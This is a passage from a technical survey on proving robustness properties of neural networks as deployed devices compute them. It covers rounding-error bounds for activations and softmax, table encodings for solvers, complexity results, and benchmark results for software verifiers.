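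These figures use the steepest slope everywhere. A verifier usually has a range for each weighted sum, and the slope within that range may be much smaller. If z is at least 3 throughout the region, the sigmoid's slope is at most 0.045, and the factor for that neuron falls from 2.5 to 0.45. The range must also include the deployed network's sums, so the verifier has to widen it by A·E before bounding the slope.

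### Rounding in the sums and changes to the weights

The device also makes errors in the weighted sums. If these are at most ρ, the error in the next layer is at most

Λ·(A·E + ρ) + δ.

For floating-point arithmetic, *TAO* (2025) derives the standard bound on the error of a sum of n numbers, which is γ times the sum of their absolute values. Here γ = (n − 1)u/(1 − (n − 1)u), and u is the largest relative error of one operation, about 0.00000006 in 32-bit arithmetic. Rounding each product before summing adds one more u per term. For a neuron with 784 inputs whose products have absolute values adding up to 10, the bound ρ is about 0.00047. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so this changes the neuron's output by at most about 0.00012, which is about half the rounding error of the activation in the example.

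This bound holds for every order of additions, so it applies even when the hardware's order is unknown. In the three-digit example by Szász and colleagues, the exact sum was 10, but the program returned 0, which was outside the verifier's interval. The absolute values of the terms add up to 2,010 and u is 0.005, so the error bound is about 41. The resulting interval, 10 ± 41, is wide but contains the program's result.

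*TAO* also derives a probabilistic bound by assuming that rounding errors are independent and average to zero. A proof about every input in a region can't rely on this assumption, because the region may contain inputs for which the errors add up instead of cancelling.

*Fixed-Point Code Synthesis For Neural Networks* (2022) divides each layer's error in the same way for chips that use fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of binary places. One part comes from computing the weighted sum and converting its coefficients, and the other comes from errors in the layer's input.

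Rounding the weights can cause far more error than approximating the activation. If the weights lie between −1 and 1 and the device rounds them to multiples of 1/127, each weight changes by up to 0.0039. A neuron's weighted sum of 128 sigmoid outputs can then be off by 0.50, which changes the neuron's output by up to 0.126, or 37 times the error of the Apple table. The proof needs no term for this error if the verifier uses the rounded weights from the start, since they are also real numbers. Converting between integer scales and rounding the network's input still need their own error terms.

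### Checking every input of an activation

The error of 0.0034 in the example is a measurement. Testing some inputs shows only that the maximum error is at least as large as the largest one found, while the proof needs an upper bound. For an activation with a single input, a program can establish that bound by trying every value that the device can represent:

1. Run the device's activation on x to obtain e(x), and report a failure if the result is NaN or infinite.
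2. Compute p(x) exactly, or an interval that certainly contains s(x).
3. Record the largest difference that is possible between e(x) and this value or interval.
4. After the last input, return the largest difference recorded.

Checking every possible input is almost instant for 8-bit and 16-bit inputs, and takes about seven minutes for 32-bit inputs at 10 million inputs per second. At the same speed, checking every 64-bit input would take about 58,000 years, so a proof for 64-bit code has to analyze the code itself.

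The second step is much easier for p than for s. Every finite floating-point input and every stored coefficient of p is an integer times a power of two, so a program can compute p(x) in integer arithmetic without rounding. To compute s(x), the program needs an exponential function with its own proved error bound.

Checking only representable inputs leaves no gaps, because the inequality for deeper networks compares p and e only at z′, a number the device has computed. The bound on the distance between p and s, however, must hold for every real number, so Schwartz and colleagues had to correct for what happens between their 1,000 sample points.

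The program can also record the lowest and highest values of e(x) − p(x) for each segment of p. The resulting input-dependent bound suits the clipped sigmoid by Schaible and colleagues.

All this assumes that each activation's output depends only on its own input, so it doesn't apply to I-ViT's integer GELU. For the tables by Shalby and colleagues, the program has to repeat the check for each shared exponent.

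### Errors in softmax

Softmax soon has too many input combinations for this method. Two 16-bit scores have as many combinations as one 32-bit number, so a program could still check them all. A third score raises the number to 2.8 × 10¹⁴, which would take almost 11 months to check at the same speed, and a row of attention scores can have thousands of entries.

However, the exponential inside softmax has one input, so its error can come from an exhaustive check. Let w_i be the exact exponentials, and suppose the device computes w_i(1 + δ_i), with every |δ_i| at most η < 1. The sum of the computed exponentials then lies between 1 − η and 1 + η times the exact sum. If the sum and the division are exact, each output changes by a factor between

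(1 − η)/(1 + η) and (1 + η)/(1 − η).

For η = 0.01, these factors are 0.980 and 1.020. In absolute terms, no output changes by more than about η/2. The largest change occurs when an output is near 1/2 and its own exponential is too large while all the others are too small, which raises the output to (1 + η)/2.

The same limit applies to the combined weight of any group of tokens. So if all the values in an attention layer lie between −1 and 1, the layer's output moves by at most about η, however many tokens there are. Adding separate bounds of η/2 for 8,192 tokens would give a bound thousands of times larger.

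The factors are wider than necessary if the errors are mostly in one direction, because softmax cancels any error that all the exponentials share. For the coarse exponential Rowmax-H15, setting η to its largest error, 0.26, allows a weight to grow by a factor of 1.70. Using separate limits for positive and negative errors reduces this to the earlier figure of 1.50. Zhu and colleagues justified this exponential by the model's measured loss, whereas earlier designs, such as I-BERT and FlashAttention-4, relied on keeping the error below storage precision.

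The same argument covers errors in the scores, because an error of τ in a score has nearly the same effect as a relative error of τ in its exponential. Blanchard and colleagues use the derivatives of softmax to show that if every score is off by at most τ, no output changes by more than τ. Their formula gives the tighter bound τ/2, because for an output g it contains the factor 2g(1 − g), which never exceeds 1/2.

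They also include the rounding in the other steps. For n scores and the formula that subtracts the maximum, the relative error of each output is at most

(n + 2 + 2(x_max − x_min))·u,

plus much smaller terms of order u², which a strict proof would have to bound too. The n comes mostly from the additions. The range of the scores appears because the subtraction of the maximum rounds its result. If the difference is −20, a relative error of u changes the exponent by 20u and the exponential by the same proportion. With 1,000 scores spread over a range of 20, the bound is 0.00006 in 32-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic it is 0.51, which is nearly useless. The formula assumes an exponential with a relative error of at most u, so for a cruder one, η has to be added separately.

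Like QUARK, version 1.3.1 of the SciPy library avoided the division by subtracting a logarithm in the exponent. Blanchard and colleagues tested this formula in simulated 16-bit arithmetic on a digit classifier's scores for 2,500 images. It was typically less accurate than the formula with division, and its error bound is larger. A proof therefore has to account for which formula the device uses.

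These factors don't help when the device rounds a small exponential to zero, because that exponential then has a relative error of 1. But the largest exponential is 1, so the sum is at least about 1, and an additional absolute error of α in each of n exponentials changes an output by at most about nα.

### Murray's floating-point certificates

Murray gives a complete argument of this kind for networks whose activations do not round, so the only errors are in the weighted sums. The argument starts from a formally verified certifier by Tobler and colleagues, which computes in exact fractions. The certifier finds a constant L such that the margin differs between any two inputs by at most L times the distance between them. It certifies an input x at radius ε if the margin at x exceeds L·ε. Because L has to hold for all inputs, it is usually much larger than necessary near x. This slack might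 absorb the running network's rounding errors, but it is not guaranteed to.

Murray shows that a proof about the surrogate does not always hold for the executed function. A search started from test images, crossed the boundary between two classes, and then narrowed in on that boundary. For each of three ordinary models, it found 30 certified images with a neighbour inside the certified radius that the running network classified differently. The radii were tiny, from about 0.00000004 to 0.000002 in 32-bit arithmetic and from 0.0004 to 0.009 in 16-bit arithmetic. At the models' standard radii, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search among images with ordinary 8-bit pixels found no counterexamples.

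It did succeed at those radii on the digit classifier with altered biases, described in the first section. In similarly altered models, it refuted 204 certificates (2.5% of the total) for clothing (Fashion MNIST) and 370 (7.9%) for colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The alterations reduced each model's accuracy by less than two percentage points. A larger L would not solve the problem, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

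Murray therefore leaves L as it is and bounds the rounding separately. Let D be a bound on the distance between the floating-point activations of a layer and the exact ones. For the next layer, the bound is

D′ = α·D + β.

This has the same form as the recursion for E, but measures the Euclidean length of the whole error vector instead of its largest entry. α is slightly larger than the spectral norm of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. β is the layer's own rounding error and grows with the size of the activations. The certifier also proves that no sum in any layer can overflow for any input in the ball.

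An input x passes if

(computed margin at x) − L·ε − E_centre − E_ball > 0.

The proof needs two rounding terms because L describes only the exact network. It has to go from the computed margin at x to the exact margin at x, then to the exact margin at another point in the ball, and then to the computed margin at that point. E_centre accounts for rounding at x, and E_ball accounts for rounding at every other point in the ball.

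The following table shows how much is lost, measured by the percentage of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the certifier proves robust. HIGGS is a particle physics task, and the two EMNIST tasks use handwritten characters.

| Model | Real arithmetic | 32-bit arithmetic | 32-bit, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
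| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| HIGGS | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes from inputs that are long relative to the radius to be certified. A CIFAR-10 image, treated as a vector, is about 207 times as long as that radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. Longer inputs lead to larger rounding bounds, and a smaller radius leaves less room for them. Network size does not explain the difference, because the 62-class EMNIST model has the same architecture. Width can still affect the loss. When Murray widened the hidden layers of the HIGGS network from 128 to 1,024 neurons, the share of certified inputs lost to rounding rose from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points.

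The last column shows how a measurement can be part of a proof. Before deployment, the certifier runs the network on x in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic and measures the distance between the two results in the last hidden layer. Adding the proved error bound for the 64-bit run, which is tiny, gives a rigorous bound on the 32-bit error at x that is usually much smaller than the worst-case bound. The certifier can't measure every other point in the ball, but the 64-bit run also gives tighter limits on the size of the activations there.

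Certifying an input takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop, after seconds to minutes of preparation per model. Murray compared the new certifier with GPUPoly, a part of the ERAN verifier that can also account for floating-point execution. GPUPoly's 32-bit version certified almost nothing on four of the five image models. A more generous version of GPUPoly, which undercounts the rounding, kept 99.6% of its real-arithmetic result on MNIST but between 1.3% and 70.0% on the others. The new certifier kept at least 98.3% on four models and 76.6% on CIFAR-10.

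It rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted, and certified nothing on the altered models at the standard radii. In 16-bit arithmetic it certified nothing, because the bounds become too large. Murray checked the theory with the Rocq proof assistant, but the Python program used in the experiments is not verified.

### Extending the certificates to smooth activations

Murray's theory requires an activation to act on each number separately, return 0 for 0, have a bounded slope and involve no rounding. Tanh and GELU fail only the rounding condition. The sigmoid also returns 1/2 for 0 instead of 0, and softmax does not act on each number separately.

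Murray expects that an activation that rounds would add one term to the existing bound. If every activation in a layer of m neurons is off by at most δ, the error vector grows by at most √m·δ, so the recursion would become

D′ = α·D + β + √m·δ.

For 512 neurons, the new term is about 0.000002 with accurate library code, which has an error of 0.0000001, and 0.077 with the Apple table. The second condition should not be a serious obstacle for the sigmoid. Murray uses it to bound the size of the activations, and the output of a layer of m sigmoids never has a length above √m.

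Two published error analyses already include activations. Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, assume that the relative error of an activation f is at most ℓu, where ℓ is a constant for the software in use. They prove that the computed output of a network is the exact output of another network with slightly different weights. In a layer with n inputs, the relative change in the weights is at most about

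(n + ℓ/κ)·u, with κ = |x·f′(x)/f(x)|.

The number κ measures how strongly a relative change in x affects f(x). For tanh, Beuzeville and colleagues used ℓ = 2, which they confirmed by experiment. At x = 0.5, ℓ/κ is about 2.4, so the activation adds little more than two roundings to the bound. At x = 5, ℓ/κ is about 2,200. Tanh is almost flat there, so only a large change in the weights could reproduce even a tiny error in its output, and the bound becomes large although the error remains small.

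In *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference*, El arar, Filip and colleagues (2025) track the relative error from layer to layer. At each neuron, they add the error from the previous layer to the error from computing the weighted sum, multiply the total by two sensitivity factors, and then add the error from computing the activation. One factor is κ. The other is the sum of the absolute products divided by the absolute value of the weighted sum, which becomes large when positive and negative products nearly cancel (for 5 − 4.99, it is 999). They use these factors to find the few sums worth recomputing in higher precision.

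Both analyses bound the error at a single input, but a robustness proof needs a bound for a whole region. If a weighted sum can be zero anywhere in that region, its sensitivity factor has no upper limit. Relative errors also cannot describe coarse activation approximations. For example, the Apple table for GELU returns about −0.0005 at x = 0, where the exact value is 0, so no value of ℓ is large enough to cover the error. Absolute errors, as used in the recursions for E and D, avoid both problems.

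### When the ideal function can drop out

If a claim concerns a single device and a program can compare p with e at every input, the proof does not need s, or any facts about the exponential or the error function. Comparing p and e directly helps most when the device's error is at least as large as the surrogate's, as with small tables and low-degree polynomials. If the device runs accurate library code, e is within about 0.000001 of s, and going through s loosens the error bound by practically nothing. It may even be more convenient, because the stated errors for libraries are relative to the ideal function.

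The ideal function is also useful when one proof has to cover many devices. Suppose two phones have different sigmoid tables, each within 0.0034 of s, and the engineer has verified the network using the first phone's table. The two tables may differ by up to 0.0068. Allowing for rounding on the first phone, the output error on the second could be about 0.07, which exceeds the margin of 0.05.

Suppose the verifier bounds the sigmoid directly, without a surrogate, and proves the same margin of 0.05 for s. Since the output weights add up to 10, the result holds for any activation that stays strictly within 0.005 of s. Different devices can therefore use the same proof, and each needs only its own check of the activation, such as 65,536 comparisons for a 16-bit format, plus an allowance for rounding in its sums. Both phones would pass if an exhaustive check confirmed their error of 0.0034. The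 8-bit table from the section on lookup tables would fail, because its error, including the rounding of the input, can reach 0.0098.

Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*, use a similarly broad description of hardware. They allow an activation to differ from the correctly rounded result by a limited number of ulps, and additions to happen in any order. They study what such networks can represent rather than how to verify them, and prove that networks with common implementations of sigmoid, tanh or GELU can still represent every function from a given set of floating-point inputs to floating-point outputs. A verifier could start from the same description to cover many math libraries at once. An enclosure measured in ulps is narrower where the activation is close to zero, so it uses less of the margin there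 than an enclosure of constant width.

The least accurate device determines the width of a shared enclosure. If a manufacturer has nine devices with errors below 0.0001 and one with an error of 0.006, an enclosure for all ten gives an output error of 0.06 in the example network, which exceeds the margin. An enclosure for the nine gives only 0.001. The manufacturer could then verify the tenth separately, using that device's own table as the surrogate.

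## Verifying the executed approximation directly

Using the device's own table as the surrogate still left an error term for rounding. If the verifier models the rounding too, it analyzes e itself, and its result needs neither a margin nor a transfer argument. This also avoids a theoretical obstacle, which is that no known algorithm settles every question about networks with ideal sigmoids. A deployed network has finitely many inputs, so a program could in principle try them all. In practice there are far too many. If each of the 784 pixels in a digit image can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10³⁷⁴. A solver therefore has to reason about large groups of inputs at once, and the right way to encode e for the solver depends on how the device computes e.

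### Tables as linear constraints

A table with four entries is small enough to write out in full. Suppose a chip stores the input of its sigmoid as a code q from −2 to 1, with a scale of 2, and the output as a multiple of 1/8:

| q | z | 8 · s(z) | Stored code y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −4 | 0.14 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 7.05 | 7 |

A mixed-integer solver needs one binary variable per entry. Call them a, b, c and d, from top to bottom. The constraints are

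a + b + c + d = 1,
q = −2a − b + d,
y = b + 4c + 7d.

Suppose a network has one whole-number input x and two hidden neurons with codes q₁ = x − 2 and q₂ = 1 − x, and it adds the neurons' outputs. For x = 1 the neurons read the entries 1 and 4, and for x = 2 they read the same entries in the opposite order, so the output is 5/8 in both cases.

To prove that the output never exceeds 5/8 for these two inputs, the solver first lets the binary variables take fractional values, which makes the problem much easier. But a mixture of the entries 0 and 7 can then replace the entries between them, so the solver proves only that the output is at most 7/8. Both codes lie between −1 and 0 for these inputs, so a simple range calculation sets a and d to 0. With these values fixed, the solver obtains 5/8 without trying any cases.

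With ideal sigmoids, the output would be 0.6192 for both inputs. A requirement that the output stay below 0.62 therefore holds for s but fails on the chip, and the solver finds the violation without an error bound.

If the chip interpolates between the same four points, the solver can describe each position on the curve as a mixture of knots:

z = −4λ₁ − 2λ₂ + 2λ₄ and output = (λ₂ + 4λ₃ + 7λ₄)/8,

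where the weights λ are not negative and add up to 1. The binary variables now select one of the three segments and set every λ to zero except those at its two ends. At z = −1, this leaves λ₂ = λ₃ = ½ and an output of 0.3125. Without the binary variables, the solver could choose λ₁ = λ₄ = ½, which also gives z = −1 but an output of 0.4375, far above the curve. An integer variable can then represent the rounding of the interpolated value.

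Tables used in practice make these problems large. The Apple table with 33 knots needs 32 binary variables per neuron, an 8-bit direct table needs 256, and TOSA's 16-bit table needs 512. A layer of 512 neurons with 8-bit direct tables needs about 131,000 binary variables, unless a range calculation eliminates most of them.

### Integer arithmetic as bit-vector formulas

A bit-vector solver represents a number as a fixed-length string of bits and each operation as a logical circuit. In the four-entry table, write q + 2 as two bits, h (high) and l (low). The three output bits, from high to low, are then

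h, (h and l), l.

For example, q = 0 gives the bits 1 and 0, and the output is binary 100, or 4. The whole sigmoid needs only one logical operation, although larger tables rarely simplify this much.

Shifts are also easy to represent, because they only move bits. Multiplication is harder, because multiplying two 8-bit numbers involves 64 products of single bits, and two 32-bit numbers involve 1,024. I-BERT's GELU needs two multiplications per value, one for the square and one for the final product, so every neuron adds two multiplication circuits to the formula.

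Narrower variables make the circuits smaller. In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) compute a range for every variable and give it only the bits that range requires. In the earlier example of I-BERT's GELU at a scale of 0.05, an input between −1 and 1 has a code between −20 and 20. The largest product is then 92,800 in absolute value, which fits in 18 bits instead of 32.

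Rounding can also become a pair of linear inequalities over whole numbers. Downing, Eiers and colleagues, in *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, use this form for fixed-point networks. If a number E loses d binary places, it rounds to n exactly when

2ᵈ·n − 2ᵈ⁻¹ ≤ E < 2ᵈ·n + 2ᵈ⁻¹.

With d = 4, the number 44 rounds to 3 because it lies between 40 and 56. A solver for linear integer arithmetic can handle these inequalities, but not the square in I-BERT, which is nonlinear.

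### Library code as a C program

Floating-point code can go to a software verifier, a tool that checks whether any execution of a program violates a stated condition. The user writes a short main program around the network. For the property from the opening example, it has three steps:

1. Let z be any 32-bit floating-point number.
2. Assume that z is at least 1.
3. Assert that sigmoid(z) is at least 0.731.

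The verifier translates the program into a formula that includes the circuits for aligning, adding and rounding floating-point numbers, then searches for a z that violates the assertion. The assumption also excludes NaN, because no comparison with NaN is true.

If the sigmoid calls the library function expf, the verifier needs the code of expf as well. Without it, the verifier has to use an assumption about what expf returns. CBMC, one of the best-known verifiers, lets most mathematical functions return any number, or any number in a plausible range. A property that holds for every possible return value also holds for the real one. But if expf can return anything, the verifier will report violations that never occur.

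Even a complete C program does not determine e, because the 1999 C standard leaves the accuracy of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to the implementation, and a compiler may or may not use fused multiply-adds. The proof holds for builds that follow the verifier's model of floating-point arithmetic.

### Theoretical and practical difficulty

Verifying a ReLU network over the real numbers with linear conditions is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and an NP-complete problem is as hard as any in this class. Verifying a quantized network can be harder. Henzinger and colleagues proved that it is PSPACE-hard if the conditions on the output are bit-vector formulas, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

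The proof relies on extremely wide numbers. It turns a logical formula with k "for all" variables into a network whose numbers have 2ᵏ bits, one bit for each combination of those variables' values. The network's description needs only a few digits to specify this width, so for k = 20 a short file describes arithmetic on numbers with over a million bits.

Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, worked out when the extra difficulty arises:

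| Network and number format | Linear conditions | Bit-vector conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already stored in the format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Fixed-point format stated separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating-point format stated separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, exact difficulty unknown |

For floating-point formats with a constant-width exponent, the last entry also becomes PSPACE-complete. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the increase to the richer language for conditions, but in their own results that language matters only when the file specifies the format separately. An 8-bit or 32-bit network that is ready to run belongs in the first row. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2025) reports PSPACE-completeness for networks that take graphs as input.

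These theorems cover ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations. But the argument that the problem in the first row is in NP should also apply to a sigmoid table or an integer GELU, because it only requires guessing an input, running the network on it and checking the conditions.

Two problems in the same class can still take very different amounts of time. Henzinger and colleagues tested a 6-bit digit classifier with 52,650 parameters, using an earlier bit-vector encoding and their own improved one. The following table shows how many robustness questions the solver settled, with the same underlying search program for both encodings:

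| Largest change to any pixel | Questions | Earlier encoding | Improved encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 92 | 99 |
| 2 | 99 | 20 | 94 |
| 3 | 96 | 2 | 71 |
| 4 | 97 | 1 | 54 |

The median time fell from 2,798 seconds to 5, a factor of about 560. The headline speedup of over three orders of magnitude comes from comparing against the earlier encoding on a slower search program, which took a median of 8,803 seconds. All these times exclude questions that the solver failed to finish.

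Almost all of the improvement came from range analysis, as in the four-entry example. Without it, the solver settled 107 of the 391 questions instead of 318. The solver still settled 315 without the narrower variables and 316 without a method for reusing multiplications.

The activation in these tests was a ReLU clipped at both ends, which has three pieces. Calculating the range of its inputs often rules out all but one piece. A sigmoid table over the same range may still have dozens of possible entries, so these speeds probably don't carry over to smooth activations.

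Downing and colleagues also used clipped ReLUs. Their tool, VerQ2, counts how many inputs in a region a quantized network misclassifies. In one region with 2,951,578,112 inputs, it found exactly 374 misclassified inputs, which random testing could easily have missed. It gave an exact count for 119 of 160 such problems with small networks, usually in about a minute. Downing and colleagues estimate that trying every input would have taken roughly 22 hours per problem. For the other 41 problems, VerQ2 could only give an upper bound on robustness.

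VerQ2 uses up to three cases for each neuron. The 8-bit sigmoid table from the section on lookup tables has 118 different outputs, so the same method would need up to 118 cases for each neuron.

### QNNVerifier and its replacement tables

Song, Manino and colleagues (2021), in *QNNVerifier*, present a tool that does accept smooth activations. It works as follows:

1. It converts a network from ONNX or another common format into C code.
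2. The user adds the assumptions about the input and the assertions about the output.
3. Frama-C, a program analysis tool, calculates a range for each neuron, and QNNVerifier adds these ranges as further assumptions.
4. QNNVerifier replaces the arithmetic with models of the chosen number format, and smooth activations with lookup tables.
5. The software verifier ESBMC searches for a violation.

The fourth step changes the function being verified. QNNVerifier checks C code that contains its own tables for sigmoid and tanh, accurate to within 0.002. A "safe" verdict applies to the deployed network only if the device uses the same tables or a transfer argument accounts for the difference.

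Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, give the formula for the size of such a table. If a function's slope never exceeds λ on an interval of length L, then

N ≥ 1 + L·λ/ε

evenly spaced entries keep the error below ε. For a sigmoid between −20 and 20, an error of 0.01 requires 1,001 entries and an error of 0.002 requires 5,001. Because the table does not interpolate, it needs many more entries than the roughly 100 knots with which an interpolated table would reach 0.002. The formula is also cautious by a factor of two, since a program that rounds to the nearest entry is never off by more than half a step.

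In the engineer's one-layer example, QNNVerifier's table would be another surrogate with an error of 0.002, and a proof with a margin of 0.05 would again not cover the device. But the tool also accepts tables from the user. If the engineer supplied the device's own table, with the right rounding, the verified activation would match the one the device runs.

The arithmetic has to match as well. Sena and colleagues give a small ReLU network,

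f = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂),

and require f to be at least 2.7 at x₁ = 0.749 and x₂ = 0.498. The exact value is 2.745. In a format with six binary places, the result depends on how the device converts the inputs. If it cuts off the extra places, f is 172/64 = 2.6875 and the property fails. If it rounds to the nearest value, f is 176/64 = 2.75 and the property holds.

QNNVerifier's published C code for a neuron converts every product to the chosen format before adding it, while many accelerators keep the sum in a wider format and round only once. QNNVerifier also requires the same precision throughout the network, so it can't directly model an integer transformer that switches between 8 and 32 bits.

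Sena and colleagues verified networks with hundreds of neurons in less than an hour. On a standard ReLU benchmark, Song and colleagues found that QNNVerifier was faster than one verifier that works on the mathematical model and about as fast as another. But for sigmoid and tanh, the speed depends on replacing the library code.

### Eight software verifiers on 912 programs

*NeuroCodeBench 2.0*, by Manino and colleagues, tests software verifiers on programs that keep their library functions. It contains 912 C programs, 450 known to be safe and 462 known to be unsafe, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The team ran eight established verifiers, each with 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program.

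To find the right answers for the mathematical and activation functions, they checked each property on all 32-bit inputs. Many textbook properties are false in floating-point arithmetic. Only 42 of the 58 properties of mathematical functions held, and 44 of the 57 for activation functions. One of the false properties is that SoftSign never decreases, and the two inputs near 15 from the first section are the counterexample.

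On average, a verifier was right about 11% of the programs and wrong about 3%, and gave no verdict on the rest:

| Verifier | Correct "safe" | Correct "unsafe" | Wrong "safe" | Wrong "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 0 | 82 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| CPAChecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 0 | 12 |
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
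| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A wrong "unsafe" verdict is a false alarm, which the user can detect by running the program on the reported input. CBMC and ESBMC provide such inputs, but Pinaka does not. A wrong "safe" verdict is a false proof, and all ten came from PeSCo, on ReLU networks that encode logic formulas. The other seven tools gave 231 "safe" verdicts, all correct, though some may have been correct by luck.

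The share of correct verdicts falls quickly as the programs grow:

| Programs | Number | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers, with 2 to 10 inputs | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 14% |
| Networks with a built-in limit on their slope | 108 | 9.8% | 0% |
| ReLU networks that encode logic formulas | 96 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| ReLU networks fitted to a polynomial | 96 | 6.6% | 0% |
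| Recurrent networks with SoftSign or tanh | 80 | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Control networks | 296 | 3% | 0% |
| Networks that estimate probability densities | 35 | 0% | 0% |

The last two groups come from the neural network verification competition. CBMC settled 80 of the control networks, and no other tool settled any. None of the eight tools verified any of the density networks, although these have only two or three hidden layers of 32 to 64 neurons.

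### Supplying the library code

Missing library functions seemed an obvious cause of the poor results, since 180 of the programs call them. Manino and colleagues therefore added the C code from either musl or CORE-MATH and ran the tools again. Adding up the published verdicts of all eight tools gives:

| Library code | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 793 | 225 |
| musl | 716 | 95 |
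| CORE-MATH | 718 | 103 |

The extra code more than halved the number of wrong verdicts but did not increase the number of correct ones. CBMC and Pinaka improved most. With musl, CBMC's false alarms fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5. CPAChecker and PeSCo made more mistakes with the extra code. Three other tools failed to reach a verdict on any program, even those that never call the added functions, which accounts for most of the lost correct verdicts.

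The scores also assume that library functions are correctly rounded. CORE-MATH's are but musl's are not, so the right answer for a few programs could change when they run musl's code. In three cases, ESBMC reported a violation only after the team added musl. The team ran those programs on the reported inputs and found no violation, so ESBMC's reports were wrong.

The competition networks show the difference between s and e in another way. The expected verdicts came from verifiers that work with real numbers, but the team translated the networks into C. The C programs also violated 206 of the 208 properties with a known counterexample. For the other two, the team tried all 11 known counterexamples and none worked. It left both properties out, because this does not prove the C programs safe. The competition's tolerance for near misses may explain these cases. The team had to trust that the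 125 properties the competition's verifiers had found safe also hold for the C code.

Even the known answers in the original *NeuroCodeBench* needed corrections. For example, the benchmark listed one tanh network as safe because its output converges to 1. In floating-point arithmetic, the output falls slightly short of 1 for some inputs, so the program is unsafe.

The benchmark has led to better tools. Manino and colleagues, who help develop ESBMC, ran its versions from 2018 to 2026 on the new programs. The 2023 version gave 295 wrong verdicts, 210 of them false proofs, mostly because of an unnoticed programming error. The 2024 version gave no wrong verdicts, after the first benchmark had exposed the error. Progress has been uneven since then, with 231 correct verdicts and ten false proofs from the 2025 version, and 114 correct verdicts and no wrong ones from the 2026 version.

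### Bounding the rounding instead of reproducing it

A verifier can account for floating-point arithmetic without modelling every bit. GPUPoly, which Murray compared with the new certifier, replaces each coefficient in its bounds with an interval and widens every sum to allow for rounding. According to *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020), the resulting bounds hold for all rounding modes and all orders of operations. This doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of floating-point operations, but that is little compared with what a bit-level formula requires. The method also loses so much precision that its 32-bit version certified almost nothing in Murray's tests. Murray knows of no other publicly available verifier that is sound for floating-point execution and has handled networks of that size.

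Mixed-integer programming allows a similar compromise. Schwartz and colleagues already attach an unknown error to each neuron to cover the distance between p and s. The same device can cover the hardware. For every neuron, the solver receives

z = Σ wᵢ·yᵢ + r, with |r| ≤ ρ, and
output = p(z) + d, with |d| ≤ δ,

where ρ bounds the rounding in the sum and δ is the proved distance between p and e. The new variables are continuous, so the number of binary variables stays the same. The solver can also see when errors don't matter. For example, rounding in the sum has no effect on a neuron whose table is flat at that point, while the layer-by-layer formula from the previous section assumes the steepest slope everywhere. Most such solvers use floating-point arithmetic themselves and accept tiny violations of the constraints, so a strict proof also needs an exact check of the answer.

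The methods differ in which activations they can handle:

| Method | Arithmetic covered | Smooth activations |
|---|---|---|
| Henzinger and colleagues | One fixed-point program, exactly | No, clipped ReLU |
| Downing and colleagues | One fixed-point program, exactly | No, clipped ReLU |
| QNNVerifier | One fixed- or floating-point program | Yes, through its own or the user's tables |
| Software verifiers | One C program | Yes, if they can handle the library code |
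| Murray | 32-bit floating point, by error bounds | Not yet |
| Mixed-integer program with error terms | Any device within the bounds | Yes, if each output depends on one input |

An engineer can also start from the proof and choose an approximation accurate enough for it. In the previous section, the 8-bit table with an input step of 1/16 was too inaccurate for a proof that allowed errors below 0.005. If the engineer reduces the input step to 1/64 and keeps the 8-bit output, rounding the input changes the output by at most 0.00195, and rounding the output adds at most another 0.00195. The total is about 0.0039, which is also the largest error where the table saturates. The new table therefore meets the proof's limit and leaves a margin of about 0.011 for rounding in the sums. Covering inputs from −8 to 8 requires 10-bit input codes and 1,024 entries, which take four times as much memory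 as before.

### When an exact verdict is worth the cost

Modelling e exactly matters most when e is coarse. The error bound of a small table can exceed the margin by which a property holds on the device, and a bit-level proof avoids this loss. Solvers also handle coarse integer arithmetic best. Modelling accurate floating-point code exactly saves almost no margin, and software verifiers do worst on such code.

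Direct verification works better on parts of a network than on the whole. A bit-level solver could prove an error bound for one activation or a small softmax, and a verifier that works with real numbers could then use that bound when checking the entire network. For an activation with a single 16-bit or 32-bit input, checking every possible input is a simpler way to get the bound.

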